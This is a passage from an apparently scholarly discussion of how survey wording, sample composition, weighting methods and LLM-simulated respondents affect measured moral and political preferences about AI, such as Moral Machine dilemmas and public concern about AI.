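(The questionnaire's figure for care is a single estimate for all versions, which did not differ significantly.)

Very liberal and very conservative people are six steps apart, so very conservative people scored about 1.3 points higher on the original loyalty items. They scored 0.6 points lower than very liberal people when the items named liberals.

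That reversed gap is weaker evidence than it seems. Voelkel and Brandt acknowledge that some altered loyalty items may have measured how much people liked the group. When they used acts that read more naturally, naming liberals removed most of the loyalty gap but did not reverse it. Judgements of care did reverse in that experiment, with conservatives more severe than liberals about harm to conservatives, and liberals more severe about harm to liberals.

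The gap between the groups changed sign in both cases, but liberals and conservatives may all have considered the acts wrong and differed only in how wrong. The experiments therefore show that wording can decide which group appears stricter, but not that it makes the groups favour opposite options.

Some of the gap remained when the items named middle-class people, a group without a clear political side. Conservatives still scored higher than liberals on loyalty (+0.12), authority (+0.16) and sanctity (+0.26). Voelkel and Brandt conclude that people care about both moral values and the interests of their own political side, and that these can conflict.

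### Whether both groups understand the question alike

Comparing two groups' average answers requires *measurement invariance*, which means that people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answer on average, whichever group they belong to. A simple model of an answer is

answer = τ + λ × strength of the value + error

Here τ is the level from which answers start and λ is how much they rise as the value gets stronger. If λ is the same in both groups, the difference between their average answers is

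gap = (difference in τ) + λ × (difference in the value)

Two groups with the same moral values can give different answers if they interpret a question differently. Suppose liberals and conservatives value obedience equally, but an item about "authority" makes conservatives think of a judge and liberals think of a bullying boss. If this raises conservatives' answers by half a point on average, the survey will show a half-point gap between groups that agree. Averaging the two groups' answers does not correct the error, because the groups have in effect answered different questions.

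Researchers usually test for invariance in stages. *Configural* invariance means that the same items belong together in each group; for example, the authority items all reflect one underlying value. *Metric* invariance adds equal λs, which lets researchers compare how strongly the value is related to other things. *Scalar* invariance adds equal τs, which researchers need to compare averages. At each stage, they set the relevant numbers equal across groups and check whether the model fits the data noticeably worse.

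The original questionnaire has done poorly on these tests. Castilla-Estévez cites studies by Davis and colleagues that found problems across racial and religious groups. Davis and colleagues suggested that some items partly measure religiosity or racial identity, which might explain the weak link between sanctity and conservatism among Black Americans. In 2020, Iurino and Saucier found no support even for the division into five foundations.

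A failed test means that an unknown part of the political gap may come from how people read or use the items, but it does not rule out a real gap. The same doubt applies to the higher sensitivity ratings that conservatives gave chatbot replies in the study by Ali and colleagues. The researchers defined "sensitivity" for participants but could not ensure that everyone applied it the same way.

### The defence of moral foundations theory

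Defenders of the theory can point out that its main pattern appears in many countries, so it is not peculiar to Americans. But the questionnaire could still exaggerate the pattern. Kivikangas and colleagues included only studies that used the questionnaire, so any distortion it causes would be present throughout their data.

Mohammad Atari and colleagues responded to the measurement problems by developing a new version of the questionnaire with a more diverse international sample, as PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* reports. Other researchers changed the analysis. In a study covered by PsyPost's *Researchers uncover different hierarchies of moral concern among liberals and conservatives*, they subtracted each person's average score across all foundations from their score on each one, to remove any general tendency to agree with everything. After this adjustment, liberals gave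 priority to care and fairness, and conservatives to loyalty, authority and purity (another name for sanctity). However, the adjustment cannot remove differences in what people picture when they read a particular item.

Judgements of concrete acts also provide some support. Blumenau and Lauderdale found gaps on care, loyalty and authority in the direction the theory predicts. They found no gap on sanctity, but Voelkel and Brandt found a clear one using acts from the same collection.

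The rating format may explain part of this disagreement. In Voelkel and Brandt's original acts, conservatives gave higher ratings of wrongness on all five foundations, by an average of 0.15 per step on the political scale. When respondents compare two acts instead, any severity they apply equally to both cancels out. Subtracting 0.15 from each figure reduces the sanctity gap from 0.23 to 0.08 and changes the care gap to −0.12, meaning that liberals give care more relative weight. The subtraction also leaves almost no gap on authority, where Blumenau and Lauderdale did find one, so the rating format cannot be the whole explanation. The samples also differed, with one study using national panels and the other using online workers who leaned liberal.

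The two formats are useful for different decisions. Someone deciding which of two harms a machine should avoid needs to know which one people consider worse. Someone deciding when a chatbot should object to a user's plan needs to know how wrong people consider the plan, and a group that is stricter about everything would want it to object more often. The evidence supports a modest political difference in moral priorities, which the original questionnaire probably overstates.

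### Equal treatment as a third option

Question format also matters when researchers ask how a self-driving car should choose between victims. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that the Moral Machine's forced choices gave respondents no way to say that cars should ignore gender.

The researchers recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and the UK through Prolific, aiming to match each population on age, gender and ethnicity, though older people remained somewhat underrepresented. They excluded 647 participants who failed attention checks. The remaining 2,352 answered eight questions about how to program the cars and were randomly assigned to one of two formats. In one, 1,129 participants had two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. In the other, 1,223 participants could also choose to treat the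 lives of men and women equally.

When respondents had two options, 87.7% chose to save women, but when they had three, 97.9% chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), the Moral Machine's creators, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, objected to the wording because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. They suggested that an equally accurate third option would be for the car to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive.

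Bigman and Gray had partly addressed this in a second study with 843 Americans. Its third option said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support was still 92.6% for ignoring gender and 84.7% for ignoring social status. But Awad and colleagues noted that on half of the questions, the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study. (The journal's version of the reply misprints this as a fall "to 27%".) On jaywalking, the most popular answer changed to saving the people obeying the law, which 53.1% preferred.

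Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the Moral Machine website. At the end of a session, visitors could move a slider for each feature to show how much it should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. More than 99% of those who saw the sliders, 585,531 people, moved at least one. The midpoint was the most common position for gender, fitness and social status, but not for age or obeying the law, where people still tended to favour the young and the law-abiding.

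Each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference based on their earlier choices. A visitor who had saved mostly women would therefore have had to move the gender slider to reach the midpoint. This probably made equality less common than it would have been with neutral starting positions. Equality was still the most common position for gender and fitness, which makes those results more convincing. The age result is less certain, although the pattern was the same when Awad and colleagues counted only people who had moved the relevant slider.

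The phrase "treat equally" also does not specify what the car should do. If a woman is in its path and swerving would kill a man, one of them will die. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced the phrase with three rules that ignore personal features: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. All 102 participants saw every rule. They chose the impartial option 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating.

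The share who preferred to ignore gender stayed high across the studies, but the share who preferred to ignore age did not.

| Study | Third option | Ignore gender | Ignore age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, first study | Treat both groups equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Bigman and Gray, second study | Decide without considering personal features | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Paulo and colleagues | Follow a stated impartial rule | 89.5% | 41.2% |

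On this evidence, a developer can be fairly confident that most people in these populations want cars to ignore gender, but whether most want cars to ignore age depends on how researchers describe the alternative.

### Whether format or composition moved the result more

Adding a third option reduced the share of respondents who chose to save women from 87.7% to no more than 2.1%. Replacing an all-male sample with an all-female one would have had a much smaller effect, because men and women in the Moral Machine data differed by only about 6 percentage points in how often they spared women.

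Bigman and Gray used recruited panels in two countries, while the Moral Machine collected answers through a website open to the world. The group that Bigman and Gray gave two options still favoured the same side as the Moral Machine's respondents on all eight features. But offering a third option changed the most popular answer on seven questions.

Adding an option changes the question as well as the format, so the comparison somewhat overstates the effect of format relative to that of sample composition. A person can want cars to ignore gender and still prefer to save the woman if a choice is unavoidable, in which case the two results describe that person's first and second choices.

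Near-unanimity also limits how far groups can disagree. If 97.9% of a sample chooses equal treatment, as on gender, and liberals and conservatives each make up half of it, at least 95.8% of each group must have chosen it, so the political gap cannot exceed 4.2 points. At 77.3%, the figure for age, one group could be unanimous while only 54.6% of the other chose equal treatment. Offering the third option would therefore nearly eliminate any political gap on gender but could leave a large one on age.

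The age results in the table cannot show whether the wording or the sample caused the differences, because both changed between studies. The first study used quotas in two countries, the second used American online workers and the third had only 102 participants. Paulo and colleagues attribute the low figure in their study to the wording. Their comparison of rules gives this some support, since the same people's answers varied by 15 points depending on the rule, but the fall from 77.3% to 41.2% is more than twice as large.

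Sample composition matters more in moral foundations research. Self-selected YourMorals users showed political gaps about twice as large as those in other samples that answered the same questionnaire. But wording can have an even greater effect. When Voelkel and Brandt randomly assigned participants to different wordings, naming liberals in the questions removed the entire authority gap.

### Asking the same people again

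A survey also records people's answers at one moment. Keswani and colleagues tested how stable such answers are by asking people to choose between the same kidney patients several times. Each session had 60 comparisons and took place within three days of the previous one. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features so that participants would not recognise the repeats.

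The analysis covered the 404 people who completed at least three of the five sessions and passed the attention checks. On average, their answers to a repeated comparison differed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Someone who saw a comparison six times and guessed every time would differ from their most common answer about 34% of the time, so even the least stable answers were well short of random. People were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient and less consistent when the features conflicted.

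To look for changes in the preferences behind these answers, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session, estimating how much weight the person gave to features such as waiting time and child dependents. They then tested whether models from different sessions predicted the same choices of patient in 10,000 random comparisons, correcting for chance agreement. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12).

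Combining the two measures, with each split at its median, gives four types of participant:

| Answers to repeated questions | Fitted model | People | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Settled priorities, with growing reliance on the most important feature |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Simplifying a more complicated way of deciding |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Steady priorities that leave difficult cases close to a tie |
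| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Changing priorities, careless answers or both |

The explanations remain uncertain because people's choices do not show their reasons. A person who gradually considers fewer features may be tired, or may have worked out what matters most. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow those that come from working out what matters, but both could produce the same choices.

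Noise can also look like a change of priorities. When a model estimates weights for eight features from 60 choices per session, the weights will vary somewhat between sessions even if the person's priorities stay fixed. One of the study's measures adds up the changes in a person's feature weights from session to session. That total can only rise, so its increase over time among the least stable participants is poor evidence of a real shift.

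Prediction over time is a better test of whether people's priorities changed. If people were merely careless, a model trained on one session would predict all later sessions equally badly. In the least stable group, prediction errors grew significantly with time for three of the four training sessions tested. This suggests that some people's priorities did change, but increasing carelessness could produce the same pattern. The participants were also the minority who kept returning, and people who dropped out may have been less consistent.

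Random inconsistency usually makes gaps between groups look smaller. If everyone answers against their settled view 20% of the time, a true gap of 0.30 between two groups' AMCEs will appear as 0.18. At 6%, it will appear as 0.26. But if one group is more inconsistent than the other, a gap can appear where none exists. Suppose that 80% of each of two groups favour the patient who has waited longer, but one group makes 6% of its choices by mistake and the other makes 20%. Measured support will be 76% in the first group and 68% in the second. A panel whose young members hurry through the questions could therefore appear to have a moral divide between young and old.

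### A party gap that reversed

A gap between groups can disappear over several years and return in the opposite direction. The clearest example is an attitude towards AI, not a moral judgement. The Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The table gives the percentage who said it did, with independents counted under the party they lean towards.

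| Year | All US adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

A researcher would have correctly concluded in 2023 that Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats, in 2025 that party made almost no difference, and in 2026 that Democrats were more worried. In every year, though, people who were more concerned than excited outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned in both parties.

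Concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026 among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while the views of moderates in both parties did not change significantly. A panel whose Democrats were mostly moderates might have missed the rise even with the right number of Democrats. Some of the shift could also reflect people changing parties, since the figures describe whoever identified with each party in a given year.

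The national figure was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, because the parties' movements cancelled out. They would not have done so in an unbalanced sample. In a panel with three Democrats for every Republican, the share who were more concerned would have been

2023: 0.75 × 46% + 0.25 × 59% = 49%

2026: 0.75 × 56% + 0.25 × 49% = 54%

The panel would have understated public concern by about three points in 2023 and overstated it by about two in 2026. Anyone comparing the two surveys would have reported a five-point rise in concern that did not happen nationally, even though the panel's political mix had not changed.

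## Whether weighting can correct an unbalanced sample

A researcher who knew the political mix of the invented panel, with its three Democrats for every Republican, could have removed the false rise in concern without recruiting anyone. If the two parties are equally common in the population, each Democrat's answer should count for 0.50 / 0.75 = 0.67 of a person and each Republican's for 0.50 / 0.25 = 2. The results become

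2023: 0.50 × 46% + 0.50 × 59% = 52.5%

2026: 0.50 × 56% + 0.50 × 49% = 52.5%

This is *post-stratification*, in which researchers sort respondents into groups, compare each group's share of the sample with its share of the target population, and reweight the answers until the shares match. This is equivalent to replacing the sample's value of p in the pooled-estimate formula with the population's. It works in this example because the panel's Republicans answer like other Republicans and the researcher knows how many Republicans are in the population. In studies of moral judgement, one or both of these conditions often don't hold.

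### The Moral Machine's census check

Awad and colleagues applied post-stratification to the Moral Machine's US visitors who had filled in the demographic survey, among whom young people and men were overrepresented. They divided these visitors into 300 cells, using six age bands, two genders, five income levels and five education levels. They took the population shares from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2012–2016, which has about 15 million records.

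To estimate the AMCEs, they weighted each cell by its share of the census data divided by its share of the visitors. For example, if young male graduates on middle incomes were 2% of visitors but 1% of the population, their answers would count half. A cell with 0.5% of visitors and 1% of the population would count double.

Only 280 of the 300 cells contained any visitors. The team dropped the other 20, which represented less than 4% of the population, because they had no answers to weight. Even if the AMCE for some feature were 0.50 lower among the people in those cells than among everyone else, including them would lower the pooled estimate by less than 0.02.

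Reweighting had little effect on the size of the nine preferences, except for the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers. The five strongest stayed in the same order. An excess of young men therefore does not explain why US visitors preferred to save more people or younger people.

The check relies on what the team calls a "strong assumption" that the people who took part resemble the people in the same cell who did not. A 25-year-old graduate who spends an evening judging driverless-car crashes may think differently about machines, risk or rules from a 25-year-old graduate who would never open the site. Changing how much the first graduate's answers count would not add the second graduate's views to the sample.

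Weighting also requires a target population, and choosing one for a worldwide study is partly a moral decision. Awad and colleagues describe three ways to combine countries. Keeping each country's share of visitors favours places where the site was popular. Weighting all countries equally makes Luxembourg count as much as India. Weighting by population gives China and India a large influence on the result. The team considered each option defensible but open to criticism, and kept each country's share of visitors.

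### Politics was not among the weights

The four traits in the Moral Machine check did not include political views, which the US census does not record. Weighting by age, like setting age quotas, helps correct a political imbalance only to the extent that age predicts political views. It also works only if the older people in the sample are about as conservative as older people in general.

Weighting can go wrong in the hypothetical passenger question, where conservatives favour passengers at +0.20 and liberals favour pedestrians at −0.10. Suppose the sample has too many young people and too few conservatives within each age group.

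| | Share under 40 | Conservatives among under-40s | Conservatives among people over 40 | Conservatives overall | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 50% | 45% | 65% | 55% | +0.065 |
| Sample, unweighted | 80% | 20% | 30% | 22% | −0.034 |
| Sample, weighted on age | 50% | 20% | 30% | 25% | −0.025 |

The weights bring the estimate closer to the true value, but its sign is still wrong. The researcher could truthfully report that the weighted sample matches the population on age and still reach the opposite of the correct conclusion.

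Leaving a trait out of the weights biases the result only if the trait is related both to taking part and to the answer, so how much it matters depends on the question. Weighting by politics would probably have changed the size of the Moral Machine's nine preferences more than their direction, since its most progressive and most conservative visitors favoured the same options. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey on AI regulation in seven countries, used weights for age, gender and education but not politics. This omission probably did little harm, because the survey found that ideology predicted neither support for regulation nor the kind of regulation people chose.

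### How little a huge sample can be worth

The Moral Machine's 2.3 million visitors might seem too many to be badly wrong. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed why numbers alone give little protection. For any sample,

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that took part, σ is the standard deviation of everyone's answers, and ρ is the correlation across the whole population between taking part and giving a particular answer. Meng calls ρ the *data defect correlation*.

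To derive the formula, let R be 1 for people who take part and 0 for everyone else, and let G be a person's answer. The sample average is the population average of R × G divided by f, the population average of R. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G divided by f. That covariance equals ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, and dividing it by f gives the formula. The formula holds however people came to take part, as long as their answers are truthful.

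Suppose that 2.3 million people out of 230 million answer a moral question on a website, that the population is evenly split, and that the correlation between taking part and answering "yes" is 0.005. Then f is 0.01, σ is 0.5, and

error = 0.005 × √99 × 0.5 = 0.025

The website reports 52.5% support when the truth is 50%. A simple random sample of 400 people has a standard error of 0.5 / √400, which is also 0.025. Meng's general formula for the number of random respondents that would be equally accurate is

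effective sample size = f / (1 − f) × 1/ρ² = (1/99) × 40,000 ≈ 404

In this example, a correlation of 0.005 arises if 1.05% of the people who would answer "yes" take part, compared with 0.95% of those who would answer "no". Meng found a correlation of about this size, but negative, between reporting a voting preference in a large 2016 survey and voting for Donald Trump.

The usual margin of error does not measure the bias from an unbalanced sample. For 2.3 million people the margin is less than 0.1 percentage points, yet the true value lies about 75 standard errors from the estimate. If the correlation between whether people respond and what they answer is 0.05, even 115 million respondents, half of this population, would give an estimate no more accurate than one from 400 randomly chosen people.

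However, the comparison makes real polls look better than they are. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) specifies that all 400 random voters must respond, fully and truthfully, which does not happen when pollsters draw 400 names.

The direction of a preference is often easier to defend than the effective sample size suggests. Suppose each person gives one answer and a share s of the sample favours an option. The population would be evenly split if supporters were s / (1 − s) times as likely as opponents to take part. Moral Machine visitors preferred staying on course 53% of the time, so a ratio of 53/47, or 1.13, would erase that preference. They spared the younger group in about three quarters of the age dilemmas, so erasing that preference would require a ratio of about 3. People who prefer staying on course could plausibly be 13% more likely to visit a site about driverless cars, but it is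 much harder to see why people who would save the young should be three times as likely to visit.

Researchers cannot calculate the real correlation from the sample, because everyone in it took part. They can learn it only when the truth is known from another source, such as official vaccination records. Using those records, *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found large errors in two enormous US surveys, one conducted through Facebook, and concluded that improving data quality reduces error more efficiently than collecting more data.

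A response, *Big data, big problems* (2021), objected that Meng's measure covers only selection, while people may also misreport what they have done. It also argued that a biased survey can still track trends well. This is true if the bias stays constant, but in the invented panel the bias changed because concern rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans.

### A matched sample that still missed Trump voters

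Elections allow a direct test of whether matching a panel to the census also corrects its political makeup. In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) examined a survey of 60,000 Americans around the 2024 presidential election. The polling company YouGov had chosen the respondents by matching each person in a sample drawn from census data to the panel member most similar in traits such as gender and race.

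The matched sample still underestimated Trump's vote share across the states. The typical error was 13 percentage points, compared with 5 points for Kamala Harris's share. By Meng's formula, California's 4,035 respondents gave an estimate of Trump's share about as accurate as a random sample of 13 people would, and Wyoming's 88 gave one about as accurate as a random sample of 17.

Those effective sizes are probably too low. They are based on all respondents, including people who did not vote, whereas the election result covers only voters. Among respondents whose votes the researchers could confirm, the correlation was about a third smaller. But the typical error for Trump was still 12 points, so non-voters do not explain most of the error.

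The survey's final weights necessarily removed the bias, because they included how people had voted. Chooi also tried a correction that a pollster could have made before the election, using the average correlation from 2016. It reduced the typical error from 13 points to 5. This worked because Trump's supporters were underrepresented to a similar degree in both years, and it might fail in an election where that changed.

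Neither remedy is available for most moral questions. Nobody counts how many people in a country think a chatbot should help with a lie, so researchers have no past survey error to use as a correction and no known result to weight the sample to. The closest substitute is weighting on past votes, which corrects the sample's party balance but not the difference between Republicans who join survey panels and Republicans who don't.

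### Two panels asked the same questions

If weighting works well, two panels weighted to the same population should give similar answers. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compared two panels in the AIMS survey, which measures Americans' moral views of AI. In late 2024 they surveyed 1,099 adults through Ipsos and partner panels and 1,510 through Prolific, using its "representative sample" option. They weighted the Ipsos answers to the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. They weighted the Prolific answers only on age, sex and ethnicity, to match Prolific's recruitment quotas.

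After weighting, the Ipsos and Prolific samples differed significantly on 82% of the survey's items. A majority in both favoured banning the development of sentient AI, but support was 66% in the Ipsos sample and 57% in the Prolific sample. The differences counted in the 82% figure can be small, because samples this large make a gap of about 4 points significant on an evenly split yes-or-no question.

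Several differences between the panels look like obvious explanations. Prolific's respondents were more liberal, averaging 2.83 on a five-point scale where 5 is very conservative, compared with 3.14 for Ipsos. They were also better educated and knew more about AI, and 64% of them had talked to an AI or robot, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample.

Pauketat and colleagues tested these explanations with an *Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition*, which splits a gap between two averages into two parts. A regression first estimates how strongly each trait predicts the answer. The part of the gap that a trait explains is then

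effect of the trait × difference between the panels' averages on that trait

Adding this up over all the traits gives the explained part. The rest comes from people with the same recorded traits answering differently in the two panels.

Average moral concern for AI was 2.94 in the Ipsos sample and 2.51 in the Prolific sample, a gap of 0.43. The measured traits together explained 4.3% of this gap, or about 0.02 points. Politics explained 1.7% of it, so perfectly balancing the samples on politics would have left the gap almost unchanged. The samples were 0.31 steps apart on the political scale, so each step can have accounted for only about 0.02 points of moral concern.

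The explained share was negative for four of the six attitudes that the researchers decomposed. The last column shows how large the gap would be if the panels had the same measured traits.

| Attitude | Ipsos average minus Prolific average | Share explained by measured traits | Gap with equal traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing minds in AI | 4.99 | −44% | 7.20 |
| Moral concern for AI | 0.43 | 4% | 0.41 |
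| Treatment of sentient AI | 0.19 | −120% | 0.42 |
| Caution about sentient AI | 0.31 | 8% | 0.29 |
| Activism for sentient AI | 0.23 | −111% | 0.48 |
| Perceived threat from AI | 0.25 | −40% | 0.35 |

A negative share means that the panels' differences in traits predict a gap in the opposite direction from the one observed. For example, people who had read or watched more about AI tended to see more of a mind in it, and Prolific had more of these people than Ipsos, yet its average was lower. Weighting Prolific to match Ipsos on AI exposure would therefore lower its average further and widen the gap on this attitude.

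None of this establishes which sample was closer to the general public's views. The Ipsos sample matched the census on more traits, which is a reason to prefer it, but it also consisted of people who had joined online panels. Its respondents were more likely to believe that sentient AI already exists (17% against 11%), which could reflect the public's views or some peculiarity of those panels.

According to Pauketat, a researcher at Prolific discussed the AIMS report and the unknown biases that different online samples may have. Pauketat acknowledges the same problem and does not call either the Prolific or the Ipsos sample better, but estimates that Ipsos costs about 40–50% more.

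Prolific has also raised doubts about answers collected elsewhere. It funded a study, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), in which its detection tool flagged around 16% of 400 responses from one survey company as possibly written by a chatbot. The study was not a reply to AIMS, and Prolific has a commercial interest in the result. But demographic weights cannot correct this kind of error, because the chatbot also supplies the age, sex and political party used for weighting.

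### Thin cells and heavy weights

Weighting on more traits to correct hidden imbalance divides the sample into smaller cells. Splitting each of the Moral Machine's 300 cells into liberals, moderates and conservatives would produce 900, many of them nearly empty.

Survey companies often avoid this problem by *raking*. They adjust the weights until the sample matches the population on age, then gender, then education. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the previous ones, so they repeat the cycle until all three match. Raking requires only each group's share of the population, such as the share of women or graduates, not the size of every combination of groups.

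The survey company Dynata weighted the samples for *Governing Artificial Intelligence* by raking. In India, only about 107 of the 2,060 respondents (5.2%) had a low level of education, and they had to represent a much larger share of the population. The Indian weights ranged from 0.28 to 17.36, so one respondent counted 62 times as much as another. If the 107 had an average weight of ten, they would account for about half of the country's weighted result.

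Large weights make an estimate noisier, because a few people's answers then decide much of it. A standard approximation by the statistician Leslie Kish gives the cost. When the weights average 1 and have a standard deviation of s,

effective sample size = n / (1 + s²)

| Country | Respondents | Standard deviation of weights | Largest weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2,010 | 0.16 | 1.46 | 1,960 |
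| China | 2,036 | 0.24 | 2.05 | 1,925 |
| United States | 2,012 | 0.23 | 1.89 | 1,911 |
| Brazil | 2,066 | 0.87 | 4.16 | 1,176 |
| United Kingdom | 2,029 | 1.89 | 16.37 | 444 |
| India | 2,060 | 2.39 | 17.36 | 307 |
| South Africa | 2,026 | 2.37 | 16.35 | 306 |

Weighting would raise India's margin of error from about 2 points to almost 6 on a yes-or-no question where answers split close to 50%. Weights also magnify careless answers, and 53% of the Indian respondents failed a demanding attention check. However, excluding everyone who failed changed the survey's results little.

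Unlike Meng's figure, Kish's measures the noise that uneven weights add and ignores any remaining selection bias, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains. India's answers are as informative as 307 random ones only if the weights have removed all the selection bias.

The seven-country survey's unweighted estimates had the same direction as the weighted ones and were similar in size or slightly larger. Some were statistically significant only without weights. For example, the Chinese preference for safety over innovation had a p-value of 0.072 with weights and below 0.05 without them. The Chinese weights hardly varied, so this was a small change that happened to cross the significance threshold. The agreement between the weighted and unweighted estimates is good evidence that the main results do not depend on the imbalance in age, gender and education, but it cannot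 rule out an imbalance in some other trait.

*Multilevel regression with post-stratification* (MRP) is another way to handle cells with few people. Researchers use the whole sample to fit a model that predicts the answer from age, gender, education and so on. They then estimate the answer in every cell, including empty ones, and average the estimates, weighting each cell by its share of the population.

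The multilevel part determines how far the model trusts each cell's own respondents. In a simple version,

cell estimate = w × (average in the cell) + (1 − w) × (prediction from the traits)

w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of respondents in the cell, and k is the variance of answers within cells divided by the part of the variance between cells that the traits don't predict. Suppose k is 25, the model predicts 60% support among young rural graduates, and all four in the sample say "yes". Then w is 4/29, or 0.14, and the estimate is 66% instead of 100%. With 100 respondents in the cell, w would be 0.80, and the estimate would depend mostly on their own answers.

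MRP could have filled the 20 cells that Awad and colleagues dropped, and it handles extra traits such as politics better than ordinary weighting does. The researcher still has to know how many people in the population belong to each cell. The census does not record politics, so those numbers would have to come from another survey or from election results, and would include any errors in those sources.

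The method also tends to hide unusual groups. If four young religious conservatives in a sample all oppose something that their traits predict they will support, the model treats most of their opposition as chance. This makes the national estimate more accurate on average, but it can erase the kind of reversal that a study of group differences is meant to find.

More importantly, MRP still assumes that participants resemble the non-participants in their cell. In the AIMS comparison, 95.7% of the gap in moral concern was between people with the same measured traits, so a better model of those traits could not remove that part of the gap.

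### Simulated respondents

Language models seem to offer a way to make up for the shortage of conservatives, or any other group. A researcher can describe a person to a model, ask it to answer as that person would, and repeat this thousands of times. Some social scientists call this *silicon sampling*.

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, tested it on dilemmas for which human answers already existed. They generated 10,000 scenarios and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The models answered with no persona and as 14 different ones, including "a conservative person" and "a progressive person". The researchers then measured how far apart two opposing personas were by combining the differences in all nine AMCEs:

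distance = √(sum of the nine squared differences)

Among the human visitors, the distance was largest for age and gender, and politics made little difference. Among the models, politics made the most difference. GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart. Spread evenly, that would be a difference of 0.16 on every preference, but much of it concerned social status. The conservative persona favoured people of high status, while the progressive one favoured people of low status.

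A researcher who added these simulated liberals and conservatives to a sample would therefore find a political reversal that is not in the human data. The persona also did not make GPT-4o a better stand-in for progressives. When GPT-4o answered as a progressive, its answers were further from those of human progressives (a distance of 1.16) than its answers without a persona were from those of visitors in general (0.85).

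Part of the contrast may come from how the study defined the groups. Many of the Moral Machine's human "conservatives" may have been moderates, whereas a model prompted only to answer as "a conservative person" may have simulated someone more committed. All three models are also several generations old.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is a wider test, covering 45 models and 20 datasets of human answers, including the Moral Machine. The models had to predict what percentage of a group would choose each option. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means doing no better than assuming every option is equally popular. If 80% of people choose A and 20% choose B, a prediction of 62% and 38% would score about 40, because 62% covers 12 of the 30 percentage points between an even split and the true 80%.

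The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Models did worst at simulating religious and ideological groups, which online panels also misrepresent most often. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where people agreed but worsened them where people were divided. The models tested date from early 2025 or before. Scores rose with model size and closely tracked performance on a test of knowledge and reasoning, so current models probably do better, though not necessarily on questions that divide people.

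Simulated answers can also have their own political slant. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) created 5,441 artificial Americans for each of three models, with traits drawn from a national election survey, and asked them ten of the survey's questions. The models gave socially approved answers too often. On every question where one answer was clearly more approved, left-leaning people also preferred that answer. Each profile had eight traits, but ideology and party influenced the answers most, so the answers varied less by age, race and religious attendance than the detailed profiles suggest.

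Two of the three models came closer to the human answers when the prompts used more neutral wording and asked what "this respondent" would think. Most of the improvements did not hold reliably from one question to the next. A researcher can detect this inconsistency only where human answers exist for comparison. To check whether a model's simulated conservatives are realistic on a new moral question, they would have to survey the conservatives whom the panel failed to recruit.

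## What a group difference means for how an AI should behave

Surveying the missing conservatives would not settle what a developer should do when groups disagree. That depends on whether the survey is meant as evidence of what people will accept, of what they are entitled to have represented, or of what is right.

### Three uses of the same survey

Developers who want to know what people will *accept* are worried about refusal, so their target population is whoever has the power to refuse. Who that is varies from case to case. Driverless cars depend on buyers and organ registers on donors, while US voters can reject sentencing algorithms by electing judges who promise not to use them, as Bonnefon and colleagues point out. A group's preference matters here even if it rests on prejudice, because a prejudiced buyer's refusal has the same effect as anyone else's.

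*Representation* concerns people's claim to a say in rules that affect them, so the target population is everyone affected, including pedestrians who will never own a car. If a sample has too few conservatives, the result is unfair as well as inaccurate, because conservatives got less than their fair share of say.

When researchers treat moral judgements as evidence of what is *right*, respondents are more like witnesses than voters. It matters more that they are informed, unbiased and have not all learned their view from the same source than that they match the population demographically. A sample of one kind of person is still a problem, because its members may share the same mistake.

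The choice of use can reverse a result. Suppose that 20% of adults might buy a driverless car and favour protecting passengers at +0.20, while everyone else favours pedestrians at −0.10. A manufacturer worried about sales should look at the +0.20. A regulator who wants to represent all road users should look at the pooled estimate:

0.20 × 0.20 − 0.80 × 0.10 = −0.04

Neither number shows whether a car ought to protect its passengers.

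### Harris's objection and the replies

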